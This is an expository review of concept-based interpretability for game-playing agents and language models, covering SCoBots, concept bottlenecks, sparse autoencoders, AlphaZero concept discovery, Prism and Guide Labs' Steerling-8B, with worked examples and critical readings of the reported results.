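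Removing the relations and leaving only the objects' properties clearly hurt the neural action selector in one game, Seaquest, but hurt the trees in six. A network can recompute a distance by subtracting one coordinate from another. A tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, so it can check whether the flag is more than 15 pixels to the right of the skier with one comparison if the distance is available. Otherwise it needs many comparisons of the skier's and the flag's positions, and even then it only approximates the rule. The named relations therefore help these trees play better, as well as helping the reader.

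### Guiding an agent through its concepts

One of the two ways experts can change a SCoBot before retraining it is to prune it, which means removing objects, properties, relations or actions that the agent should not need. In Pong, for example, they can remove colours and the "fire", "left" and "right" buttons, which do nothing useful there. Pruning stopped the Pong agents from following the opponent's paddle. It also shortens training, because the number of possible relations grows quickly with the number of objects. Training on Kangaroo took over 21 hours without pruning and about 6 hours with it.

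But experts can prune too much. In Boxing, they removed the fighters' previous positions and all speeds and velocities, which left the agent with no direct information about movement, and the average score fell from 97 to 69. Delfosse and colleagues do not explain the drop, but the missing information is a likely cause.

The other form of guidance is an extra reward written in terms of the concepts. Its general form is

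R(Γ) = Σ α_g · g,

a sum over the relational concepts g, each multiplied by a weight α_g that an expert chooses. A positive weight rewards the agent when the concept's value is high, and a negative weight penalises it. The Pong reward for staying level with the ball is a negative weight on one vertical distance. An untrained agent normally needs about 2,200 steps to win its first point, and this reward brings a winning shot about every 820 steps.

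Skiing shows why such help can matter. The game deducts a little at every step for elapsed time but penalizes missed flags only at the end of the run, so an agent can hardly tell which turns were good. The experts added rewards at every step for approaching the flags and for speed. With these rewards, the guided agents averaged −6,530, not far from the human reference of −4,336. The deep agents and the unguided SCoBots did worse than random play, which scores −17,098.

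In Kangaroo, too, the agent receives a reward at every step, for climbing and for moving towards the joey. The code uses the kangaroo's height to work out which way she should go, and rewards a pixel of climbing a fifth as much as a pixel of sideways movement. A person can read this code and see what behaviour it encourages. But the experts have already given the agent most of the route, so its success is better evidence of how easily people can instruct it than of what it can learn.

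Only the SCoBots were trained with the extra rewards. A deep agent could train on them too, because only the program that computes the rewards needs the objects' positions. The large gaps between the two kinds of agent in Skiing and Kangaroo therefore show the value of defining rewards in terms of named objects, and only partly the value of a policy that uses those objects.

### Named concepts in teams of agents

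Other researchers applied concept bottlenecks to groups of agents before SCoBots existed, and *CausalXRL* (2026) lists both as prominent extensions of the idea. Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, introduced Concept Bottleneck Policies, in which every agent in a team acts on a set of named concepts. Unlike SCoBots, these agents learn to estimate their concepts from labels while they learn to play. Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), gives the quantity that training minimises as

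L = L_RL + λ L_C,

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss and L_C is the error on the concepts. By changing concept values and watching what the team did, Grupen and colleagues could detect whether the agents had learned to coordinate and whether one of them was leaving the work to the others. The teams performed as well as teams without a bottleneck.

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea on robots. In a game of tag, attackers try to reach a goal and defenders try to stop them. Each defender estimates which attacker to pursue, whether that attacker is within reach, what strategy the attackers are using, and the direction and distance of every opponent. These estimates form a bottleneck, because the defender acts on them alone. In simulated games with two robots on each side, defenders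 with the bottleneck won 83% of the time, compared with 19% for defenders without it. The concepts acted as hints about what matters in the game, and the researchers had designed them to be sufficient for playing it.

Defenders with the bottleneck did much worse when the same policies ran on real robots, winning only 25% of 20 games. The win rate of defenders without a bottleneck rose to 35%, although they mostly drove in circles trying to tag whatever came near. When the researchers had a program correct every wrong concept value at each step, the win rate with the bottleneck rose to 95%. So the rules for choosing actions still worked in the real world, and the fault was in the concept estimates.

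This is some of the best evidence for forcing every decision through named concepts. The researchers also tested policies with fewer named concepts and an extra, unlabelled channel that could carry anything else. These policies won 10% of the real games without corrections and none with them. The program could not correct direction and distance because they were not among these policies' named concepts. However, a person could not have made the successful corrections by hand, because the program made them at every step of a moving game.

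### What the design needs from people

SCoBots get object positions from the game's memory, through a program called OCAtari. A robot or car can't get the positions of the objects around it that way. Delfosse and colleagues note that learned extractors can replace OCAtari, but with some loss of performance.

The list of concepts also limits which games an agent can play. Ms. Pac-Man takes place in a maze, but SCoBots have no concept for a wall or a route. A ghost can be ten pixels away in a straight line but much farther along the corridors. Delfosse and colleagues suggest adding a path-finding program to calculate the length of the route, but somebody first has to notice that the concept is missing and write the function.

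Even a simple concept may need a different definition in each game. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRAIL* that being "left of" a ladder in Kangaroo is useful only if the player is on the same floor, whereas in Seaquest a diver's relative height doesn't matter. In Skiing, the useful reference point is the middle of the gate, not either flag. Experts have usually written these definitions by hand. Learning concepts from examples avoids this work but requires labels, and Knab and colleagues observe in their survey that fully labelled data sets are rare.

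Finally, a tree can be too large to understand even if every question in it is clear. Anyone can follow one path through the 769 nodes of Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree, but few people could predict what the whole tree will do. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this criticism of VIPER's deep trees.

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, respond by using readable rules for fewer decisions. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, an earlier agent that chose every movement by logical rules needed 16 rules and an average of about 24 checks per decision. Their agent has four rules and needs about three checks, because the rules only choose between skills. The submarine surfaces if its oxygen is low or it has collected all the divers. Otherwise it fights a nearby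 enemy, or rescues a diver if no enemy is near. A language model drafts the rules from the game's manual, and a person corrects them. Each skill is a neural network with its own readable reward. The agent scored higher and rescued more divers than the deep agents in the comparison.

Anyone can read the four rules and see why this submarine is fighting, but the rules don't show how it aims. They would look the same if its fighting skill relied on a shortcut like the one in Pong.

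## The case for concepts the network finds by itself

The Seaquest agent still relies on neural networks for its skills, and most strong agents are entirely neural networks. People who favour discovered concepts accept this and search the trained network for the quantities it has learned to use.

One reason to let the network find its own concepts is the work of labeling human-defined ones. Koh and colleagues' bird model used 112 attributes and 11,788 photographs, which makes about 1.3 million values for a single narrow subject. An Atari agent processes 20 million frames in one training run. Objects' positions in a game can be read from its memory instead of labeled by hand, but this isn't possible outside a game.

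A list of concepts written in advance also contains only what people thought to include. The SCoBots had no concept for a route through the maze in Ms. Pac-Man because nobody had written one. If an ordinary network had learned to compute something like the length of the route to a ghost, researchers might find that concept by searching the network's activations, even if nobody had thought of it beforehand.

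The most ambitious argument is that a strong agent may use ideas that people have no words for. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what people know from what a machine has learned. Human labels can cover only the overlap, so a method that starts with them will miss anything that only the machine has learned. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it. A bottleneck built from the Go concepts of the time might have had no way to represent the reason for it.

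Schut and colleagues argue that people can learn new concepts from examples, as chess students do when they solve a series of puzzles on one theme, so a concept without a name could still be useful to someone inspecting an agent. An experiment can test whether people can learn a machine's concepts this way.

### Learning to see without labels

Delfosse and colleagues warn that concepts learned without supervision may not be human-aligned. They cite three works that they describe as unsupervised concept bottlenecks, but none of them was an attempt to make an agent readable. These works are better examples of how agents learn from images without labels than of how discovered concepts can help someone inspect an agent.

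Jabri, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to spare people the work of inventing practice tasks. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent practises many tasks so that it can pick up a new one quickly, and people usually write those tasks by hand. Jabri and colleagues' method, CARML, lets the agent move around, sorts its recorded paths into groups that look alike, and turns each group into a task. The reward for being in situation s during the task made from group z is

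r(s) = λ log q(s | z) − log q(s).

Here, q(s | z) is how common the situation is within the group, q(s) is how common it is overall, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The first term draws the agent towards situations typical of the group, and the second towards situations it has rarely seen.

In a simulated room with five objects, agents that had practised this way could reach a target object in up to 71% of tests after four short attempts. Agents without the practice needed more than a hundred times as much experience to do as well. When the researchers drew the groups on a map of the room, some covered one area and others spread across the whole room, so a person could interpret at least some of them. But the grouping depends on which images are easy to tell apart, and Jabri and colleagues write that the resulting tasks are "in no way guaranteed" to match the ones people set later.

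In *Vision-Based Robot Navigation through Combining Unsupervised Learning and Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2019) modelled a robot's navigation on two kinds of neurons found in many animals. Place cells fire at a particular location, and head-direction cells fire when the head points a particular way. They trained artificial versions of both on sequences of camera images, using a modified form of slow feature analysis, an algorithm that looks for quantities that change slowly while the pixels change quickly, such as the robot's location. The robot then builds a map from these cells and uses it to plan routes.

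The researchers restrict the learning in this system so that it produces the type of cell they want. They aimed at human concepts, such as location and direction, and used a learning principle instead of image labels to get them. So this work fits Delfosse and colleagues' contrast less well than the other two.

The third work, Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, aimed to make agents learn from fewer observations. Reinforcement learning from pixels is slow partly because an occasional reward says little about what is in an image. CURL gives the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, a second exercise that needs no reward. The exercise is a form of contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise when two altered images come from the same original:

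1. CURL takes a past observation, which for Atari is a stack of four consecutive frames.
2. It cuts out two random squares of 84 by 84 pixels from the 100-by-100 image, using the same cut for every frame in a stack.
3. The encoder turns one crop into a list of numbers q, called the query. A slowly updated copy of the encoder turns the other crop into k₊, the matching key.
4. Crops of other observations give non-matching keys.
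5. Training adjusts the encoder so that q resembles k₊ more than it resembles any other key.

CURL measures resemblance by qᵀWk, where W is a table of learned weights, and minimises

L = −log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / Σ exp(qᵀWkᵢ) ],

where the sum runs over all the keys, including the matching one. Suppose the matching key scores 2 and two others score 1 and 0. The fraction is 7.39/11.11, or 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the matching score to 4, the fraction rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07. The encoder also learns from the game's rewards at the same time.

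On simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole, CURL's median score after 100,000 steps was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, a leading earlier method. On most of the 16 tasks tested, it learned nearly as fast as an agent that received the true positions and speeds. That is good evidence that the encoder, without being given a list of concepts, had extracted much of the information a person would have put on one.

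None of the encoder's numbers has to correspond to one item on such a list. The loss falls whenever the encoder captures a feature that survives cropping and distinguishes one moment from another. In Pong, the gap between ball and paddle qualifies, but so does the score at the top of the screen. The encoder can also spread the gap across fifty numbers without penalty. Srinivas and colleagues had no reason to prevent this, because they judged CURL by how quickly agents learned. A person who wants to interpret such an encoder needs another method to separate its numbers into concepts.

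### Dictionaries of directions

Dictionary learning is the most common way to do this. A researcher runs the network on n inputs and records the activations of d neurons in a table A, with one row per input. The method then looks for two other tables such that

A ≈ ZD.

Each of the k rows of D is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across the d neurons. Each row of Z lists how much of each direction is present in one input. The directions are the candidate concepts, and the entries of Z are their values.

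Many pairs of tables fit equally well, so every version of the method adds a condition. Non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative entries. K-means clustering allows only one direction per input, so each row of Z has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Sparse dictionary learning allows several directions per input but favours using few.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the dictionary holds three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For one Pong frame, the neurons' activations are 1.2 and 1.6. They can be described as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. Both descriptions are exact, but the second is sparser because it uses only one direction. If the third direction is active whenever the ball is close to the paddle, a researcher has found a concept that neither neuron represents alone. A dictionary with more directions than neurons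 can separate concepts that share the same neurons.

A sparse autoencoder learns such a dictionary with a small network of its own. It first turns an activation vector a into codes z = max(0, aW + b), where W and b are learned and negative results become zero. It then rebuilds the activations as â = zD. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|.

The first term measures what the reconstruction misses, and the second penalises large or numerous codes. With λ = 0.1, the description that uses one direction has a loss of 0.20 and the one that uses two has a loss of 0.28, so training favours the first. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because training could otherwise shrink the codes and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making the codes sparser.

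People interpret direction j by looking at the inputs for which zⱼ is highest. As with a concept bottleneck, they can also intervene by changing zⱼ, rebuilding the activations and running the rest of the network on them. But unlike a bottleneck, a sparse autoencoder isn't needed to run the original network, so information missing from its reconstruction can still affect the action. A list of active directions may therefore be an incomplete account of a decision. Training the autoencoder again may also produce a somewhat different dictionary.

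The best reason to expect such a search to find recognisable concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself, and nothing in its training favoured human-like play or activations. Yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes, which need human labels, to predict the values of many human chess concepts accurately from its activations. They also applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels, and found several factors that people could interpret. At least some human chess concepts therefore seem to be useful enough for a network to arrive at independently.

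### Looking for concepts that people lack

Probes for human concepts can't find the part of M that lies outside H. Schut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, therefore looked for concepts in AlphaZero without specifying them in advance. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which in practice is a direction in the network's activations that is useful for a task and contains nothing superfluous.

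AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. The search then tries sequences of moves and replies, and AlphaZero plays the first move of the sequence that comes out best. For every position, the researchers therefore have a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and others that it rejected, and they assume that a concept explains the preference.

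Let zₜ⁺ be the network's activations t moves into the preferred line and zₜ⁻ the activations t moves into a rejected one. The concept vector v is the solution to

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t up to T.

The L1 norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero. The constraints require the concept to be at least as present in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every step. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines that the search rated about equal, because AlphaZero may have chosen between them arbitrarily. They also add constraints from rejected lines that branch off a move or two later, which makes v less likely to mix several ideas.

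As written, these constraints allow v = 0, so a working version needs another condition, such as requiring a difference of at least 1. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the lines are two steps long. The first neuron is higher by 2 in the preferred line at both steps. The second is higher by 1 and then lower by 1, and the third does the opposite. The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), because only the first neuron distinguishes the lines consistently. The two AlphaZero layers that the researchers searched have 16,384 numbers each.

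In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the first version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. They found each vector from some positions and tested whether its constraints held on others. In one of the layers they searched, the constraints held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for a standard set of strategic themes and 76% for quantities from the chess program Stockfish. Ten labelled positions were often enough for the piece concepts. Pushing the network's activations towards the vector for a strategic theme also helped it solve puzzles on that theme, so these vectors affected its play rather than merely correlating with it.

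### Filtering for novelty and usefulness

Without labels, the method produces many vectors that are familiar, useless or specific to one position. The researchers started with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 61% in a match between them. Concepts found in such positions are probably ones that AlphaZero learned late.

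They next tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each vector, they collected positions, called prototypes, in which the vector satisfied the constraints. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest. Students improved more after training on prototypes than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

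The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network. From each set they extracted a list of basic directions, and they then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k directions on each list. The novelty score is

(error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games).

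They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every thousand candidates would pass both filters.

"Novel" has a narrow meaning here, because the score measures only which activation patterns human games produce in AlphaZero's own network. An idea could score as novel even if grandmasters know it but rarely get to use it. AlphaZero's games did produce more varied activations than human games in both of the layers the researchers searched, although the positions were no more varied. One layer had 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, and the other had 6,771 and 6,544. These differences of about 5% and 3% are consistent with AlphaZero having some concepts of its own, but they don't show what the concepts are.

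One of the surviving concepts appears in an early position with White to move. A grandmaster put a bishop on e3, following the usual advice to bring pieces out and control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5 instead. Black advances a pawn to h6 to chase the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to e3. This gives the position the grandmaster wanted, except that Black's pawn is now on h6, where it leaves the king more exposed.

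In one of the continuations that AlphaZero calculated from there, White soon gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count trades 9 points for 6. White gets no immediate checkmate or further material in return and continues to develop. White is better if the pawn is on h6 but losing if it isn't. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but it is unusual to provoke a weakness in order to make possible a queen sacrifice that doesn't pay off immediately.

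In another prototype of the same concept, White pushes a pawn that was sheltering White's king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of pieces, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the positions have in common. They also compared the concept's vector with those of human-labelled concepts and found links to "space" and "recapture". These labels help a reader understand the concept somewhat, but neither is an adequate name for it.

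### The test with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach such concepts to four chess players, whom they thank by name in the first version of the paper: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they solved puzzles without help. In the second, they saw AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. No one told them which puzzles belonged together or described a concept to them in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

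| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. (The last reported change matches a score of 7 out of 16, since 7 out of 15 would be a gain of 9 percentage points.) On the concept involving the bishop and the queen sacrifice, one player's score rose from zero out of four puzzles to two out of four. The players described some of the ideas as "something new" and "not natural".

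This result is encouraging but statistically weak. Of the 13 concepts, the players did better on 8, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small for these counts, since even the most uniform set of changes that fits them gives about 0.3. The gain may still be real, but it is much less certain than the reported standard error implies. Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept.

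A larger problem is that the study had no comparison group for the human players, though the researchers did compare prototypes with random positions from AlphaZero's games when they taught the student networks. The players may have learned only that the answer in these puzzles tends to be a strange-looking move, which would have helped them in the third phase whatever the concept was. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely for players who constantly look for unusual ideas. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions could have shown whether this was the case.

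Scoring players on whether they chose AlphaZero's move may also have hidden some learning, because players sometimes mentioned that move in their written comments and then chose another. Players didn't learn some concepts at all. One involved giving up material for space. A player who had found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson missed it in another puzzle afterwards. Other researchers can't easily repeat the experiment, because AlphaZero's code and games are not public.

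Even a perfect result would have shown more about learning from an agent than about inspecting one. The players learned to find some of AlphaZero's moves, but nobody asked them to predict its mistakes or identify the concept behind a given decision. An agent whose decisions depend only on its discovered concepts would be easier to inspect.

### Concepts with numbers for names

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, built such an agent for Go on a small board of 7 by 7 points. The first step is to train an ordinary agent and freeze its encoder, which turns each position into 128 numbers. K-means clustering then sorts the encoded positions from many games into 64 groups, each with a centre μₖ. A new position o belongs to the group with the nearest centre:

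c = argminₖ ‖f(o) − μₖ‖.

Finally, Pravetz trains a new policy whose only information about the board is the group's number, c. The groups are the concepts, named C0 to C63.

With this bottleneck, the policy's input is one of only 64 numbers, so someone could print the whole policy as a table with 64 rows, each ranking the 50 possible actions. Yet the agent won 99.1% of its games against the Go program GnuGo, compared with 98.5% for the unrestricted agent it came from.

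Pravetz tested whether the concepts affect play by overriding them. In each of 500 positions, the policy received the numbers of five wrong concepts, one at a time, and its move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. Some effect was inevitable because the policy has no other input. Still, the result shows that most concepts lead to different moves and that the policy doesn't play the same move everywhere.

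A second test ablated a concept by playing random legal moves whenever it was active. Ablating C16, which covers 15.4% of positions, cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Ablating the most common concept, C47, which covers 33.0%, cut it only to 90.6%. How often a concept occurs is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters, and someone who can study only one of the 64 concepts should start with C16.

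GnuGo was an easy opponent, however, and its difficulty settings have no consistent effect on so small a board. Another of Pravetz's agents, trained to imitate GnuGo, put every position it met into a single concept, so its policy was effectively one fixed list of preferred moves. It still won 98% of its games. A high win rate in this setting is therefore not evidence that the 64 concepts capture much strategy, although the drop after ablating C16 shows that the moves made in C16 positions matter.

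Pravetz also used the concepts to copy a policy from one agent to another without further training, by pairing each of the first agent's concepts with a similar one in the second. For two of the six combinations of agents, the copied policy beat GnuGo in 69.5% and 76.4% of games. The first of these combinations won only 9.2% without the pairing step. If this holds up against stronger opponents, discovered concepts could be useful for moving skills between machines even when nobody can interpret the concepts. But the other four combinations failed to win reliably, and random pairings ranged from losing every game to winning almost all of them.

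The approach failed in Breakout. The original agent collected 15.1 points per life, and the version restricted to 64 concepts collected 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz attributes the failure to clusters that group frames that look similar but need opposite moves because the ball is travelling in different directions. A person listing concepts for Breakout would almost certainly have included the ball's velocity.

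In Go, the clustering worked well enough for play, but it left the concepts without meanings. Someone who inspects a game can see that C16 was active, look up the table row that produced the move, and know that the agent wins far fewer games without C16. She can't tell from this whether C16 is about a threatened group of stones, a stage of the game or something players have no word for. She would have to collect positions from the group and look for a common feature, but there may not be one, because K-means puts every position into a group, even if it fits none of them well. Pravetz leaves describing the concepts in words to future work. The concept's number doesn't help either, because clustering the same positions again from a different random start changes the numbering and many of the groups' members.

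## The case for combining named and discovered concepts

Pravetz showed that a Go agent depended on concept C16 but could not show what C16 meant. The SCoBots' distances had clear meanings, but none measured a route through a maze. Some researchers therefore combine the two approaches. They name the concepts they can, let the model learn others to cover what the named ones miss, and measure how much of each decision depends on each kind.

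The main argument for combining named and discovered concepts is that a named list is rarely complete. A model limited to an incomplete list can lose accuracy, or it can encode the missing information in the values of the named concepts, which researchers call leakage. The labels then don't describe everything those values contain. Giving the extra information its own channel should make leakage less likely, and a reader can then see how much of a decision the named concepts don't explain.

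However, an agent can come to rely mainly on the extra channel. Zabounidis and colleagues' tag-playing robots did far worse in real games when an unlabelled channel replaced some of their named concepts. So a combined design has to keep its unlabelled part small or make it readable.

### A word's score as a sum

The largest model built this way is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that the San Francisco company Guide Labs released in February 2026. It doesn't play games, but each word it writes is a choice, much like an agent's action. Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains how the design splits that choice into parts.

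A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, its layers produce a hidden state h, a list of numbers (4,096 in Steerling). An output layer then gives every token y in the vocabulary a score, h · W_y, where W_y is a list of learned weights for that token. A higher score makes the token more probable.

Steerling has a concept module between the last layer and the output layer. It rewrites the hidden state as

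h = k̂ + û + ε,

where

- k̂ is the sum of 33,732 named concepts, each with an activation between 0 and 1 multiplied by a learned direction;
- û is the same kind of sum over 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels in training;
- ε is the residual, meaning whatever the two sums miss.

In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts can contribute at one position. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, the score splits in the same way:

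score of y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y.

Suppose a model is completing "The tenant took the landlord to …" and its hidden state is h = (3, 2). The named concept "tenancy law" has activation 0.9 and direction (2, 0), so it contributes (1.8, 0). The named concept "sport" has activation 0.1 and direction (0, 2), so it contributes (0, 0.2). A discovered concept, D17, has activation 0.5 and direction (1.6, 2.4), so it contributes (0.8, 1.2). That leaves a residual of (0.4, 0.6). If the output weights are (1, 0.5) for "court" and (0.5, 1) for "task", the two scores break down as follows.

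| Part | Score for "court" | Score for "task" |
|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law (named) | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Sport (named) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| D17 (discovered) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Residual | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The model ranks "court" above "task". If someone sets "tenancy law" to zero and leaves the other parts unchanged, "court" falls to 2.2 and "task" to 2.6, so "task" ranks higher. A reader can predict this from the table without running the model again.

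To measure how much of a score passes through concepts, Guide Labs adds the sizes of the named and discovered contributions and divides by the total size of all three parts. For "court", this gives (1.9 + 1.4)/4.0, or 82.5%. Named concepts account for 47.5% and the discovered concept D17 for 35%.

However, a concept can make up a large part of a word's score and still have little to do with why the model chose that word over another. D17 adds a lot to the scores of both "court" and "task", but slightly more to "task". Only "tenancy law" adds more to "court".

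### Keeping the parts apart

The split into three parts would be exact even if the concepts were nonsense, because the residual is defined as whatever they miss. Training has to make the named concepts match their labels, stop the discovered ones from duplicating them, and keep the residual small. Guide Labs trains the whole model from the start to minimise

L = L_words + λ₁ L_concepts + λ₂ L_rest + λ₃ L_overlap,

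where the λs set how much each extra goal counts.

- L_words is the usual error in predicting hidden words, which the model computes after the concept module.
- L_concepts compares the named concepts with labels. Each label says that a concept appears somewhere in a passage of roughly 150 tokens, but not where. The model therefore combines its estimates for the tokens into the probability of at least one appearance, 1 − Π(1 − kₜ). Estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens combine to 0.64.
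- L_rest trains the discovered concepts to supply what remains of h after subtracting the correctly labelled named concepts.
- L_overlap penalises correlation between the named and discovered parts. It detects only linear relationships, so the two parts could still share information in more complicated ways.

Training also removes the residual at random, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model learns to work without it. To limit leakage, training replaces the model's estimates of the named concepts with the correct labels all the time at first, about half the time from the midpoint, and never by the end. In a small trial, Guide Labs phased out the labels early. The model predicted words just as well, but the match between concepts and their names stalled at about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.7 when the labels stayed in use half the time. A model can therefore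 perform well on its main task while its concepts fail to match their names.

### Who named 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs used a system called Atlas to annotate 1.5 trillion tokens of text, far too much to label by hand. Atlas began with 6.6 million documents, cut into 44 million passages. A language model tagged each passage with short phrases, about 500 million in all, of which 14 million were distinct. Atlas sorted these into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. The language model gave each remaining cluster a name and a one-sentence description. A smaller network then learned to label the rest of the text. Most of the concepts are topics, but the list also includes about 80 tones of voice, 38 references to demographic groups and 8 categories related to AI alignment.

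These concepts count as named because labels fixed their meanings before training, but a language model, Mistral Small, wrote nearly all of the labels. The same model also rated the quality of the tags and concepts, and later judged whether Steerling's concepts matched their names. If it mislabels a topic, its ratings may contain the same mistake.

Guide Labs therefore also tested the names on people. Nine annotators saw lists of words characteristic of 100 concepts, without the names. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and judged 17% incoherent. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing the source of each name. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less. The machine-written names seem to fit their word lists well. The test is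 weaker evidence about the labels on individual passages. Mistral Small gave those labels an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5 on text that the labelling network hadn't seen.

### What the concepts cost

Developers are unlikely to force large models to use concepts if doing so reduces performance more as models grow. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) argued that the loss is like a "fixed tax", meaning that it does not grow with model size. They trained models of three sizes with and without the concept module, and both versions had nearly the same average accuracy on five tests.

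The later technical report compares models with and without the concept module over a range of training budgets. Ten times the computation reduced the prediction error of a standard left-to-right language model by about 13% without the module and about 15% with it. For models of Steerling's type, which fill in hidden words within a block of text, the reductions were about 11% and 15%. Guide Labs points out that the module takes up most of the parameters in the smallest models, which makes them unusually poor and the later improvement look steep. The larger reductions therefore don't mean that concepts help models learn. In Steerling itself, the module accounts for about 4% of the parameters.

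The results make it unlikely that the performance loss from training with concepts grows rapidly within the tested range. But that range is narrower than the report's phrase "three orders of magnitude" implies. The largest model with concepts in these comparisons used only about 31 times as much computation as the smallest. Steerling used roughly 250 times as much as that largest model, and the report compares it with other developers' models, not with a copy trained without concepts.

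Those other models had 2 to 16 times as much training computation. The scores below are percentages, and the average covers seven tests.

| Model | Average | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
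| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

Guide Labs describes Steerling as within about 10% of these models on average, which is roughly right, since the other six average 57.8. But Steerling beats the two weakest only because of the mathematics test, where its score rose from 14% to 44% after a final stage of training on a mixture that included extra mathematics and code. On the other six tests, Steerling averages about 53, while those two models average 54 and 55. All these models are small and far behind the best current ones, so the comparison shows that a model with a concept module can be competent, but not that the method would work in the best models.

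More surprisingly, the concepts improved with scale. As training computation grew, the models detected named concepts more accurately, separated them better from the discovered ones, and passed more of each score through concepts. The words each concept promoted also matched its name better. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training data. Larger models were better at detecting and separating concepts, while more training text mainly improved the match with the names. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore have to choose between improving detection and separation and improving the match with the names.

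These trends are useful for planning, though individual models varied a lot around them. Guide Labs used the small models to predict that 92% of Steerling's scores would pass through concepts, and the actual figure was 88%.

### How much passes through the names

When Guide Labs released *Steerling-8B* (2026), it reported that concepts supplied over 84% of the contribution to each token's score. The technical report puts the share at 85.1% after the main training and 87.6% after the final stage. All three figures combine named and discovered concepts, and Guide Labs doesn't report the share for each kind.

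The only published split between named and discovered concepts comes from *Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026), by an engineer who ran the model on a desktop machine. In the sentence "Python is a popular programming language", named concepts accounted for 7–18% at each token, and discovered concepts made up the majority. One short sentence can't establish an average for the whole model, and it is unclear from the write-up whether the percentages measure the same quantity as Guide Labs' 84%.

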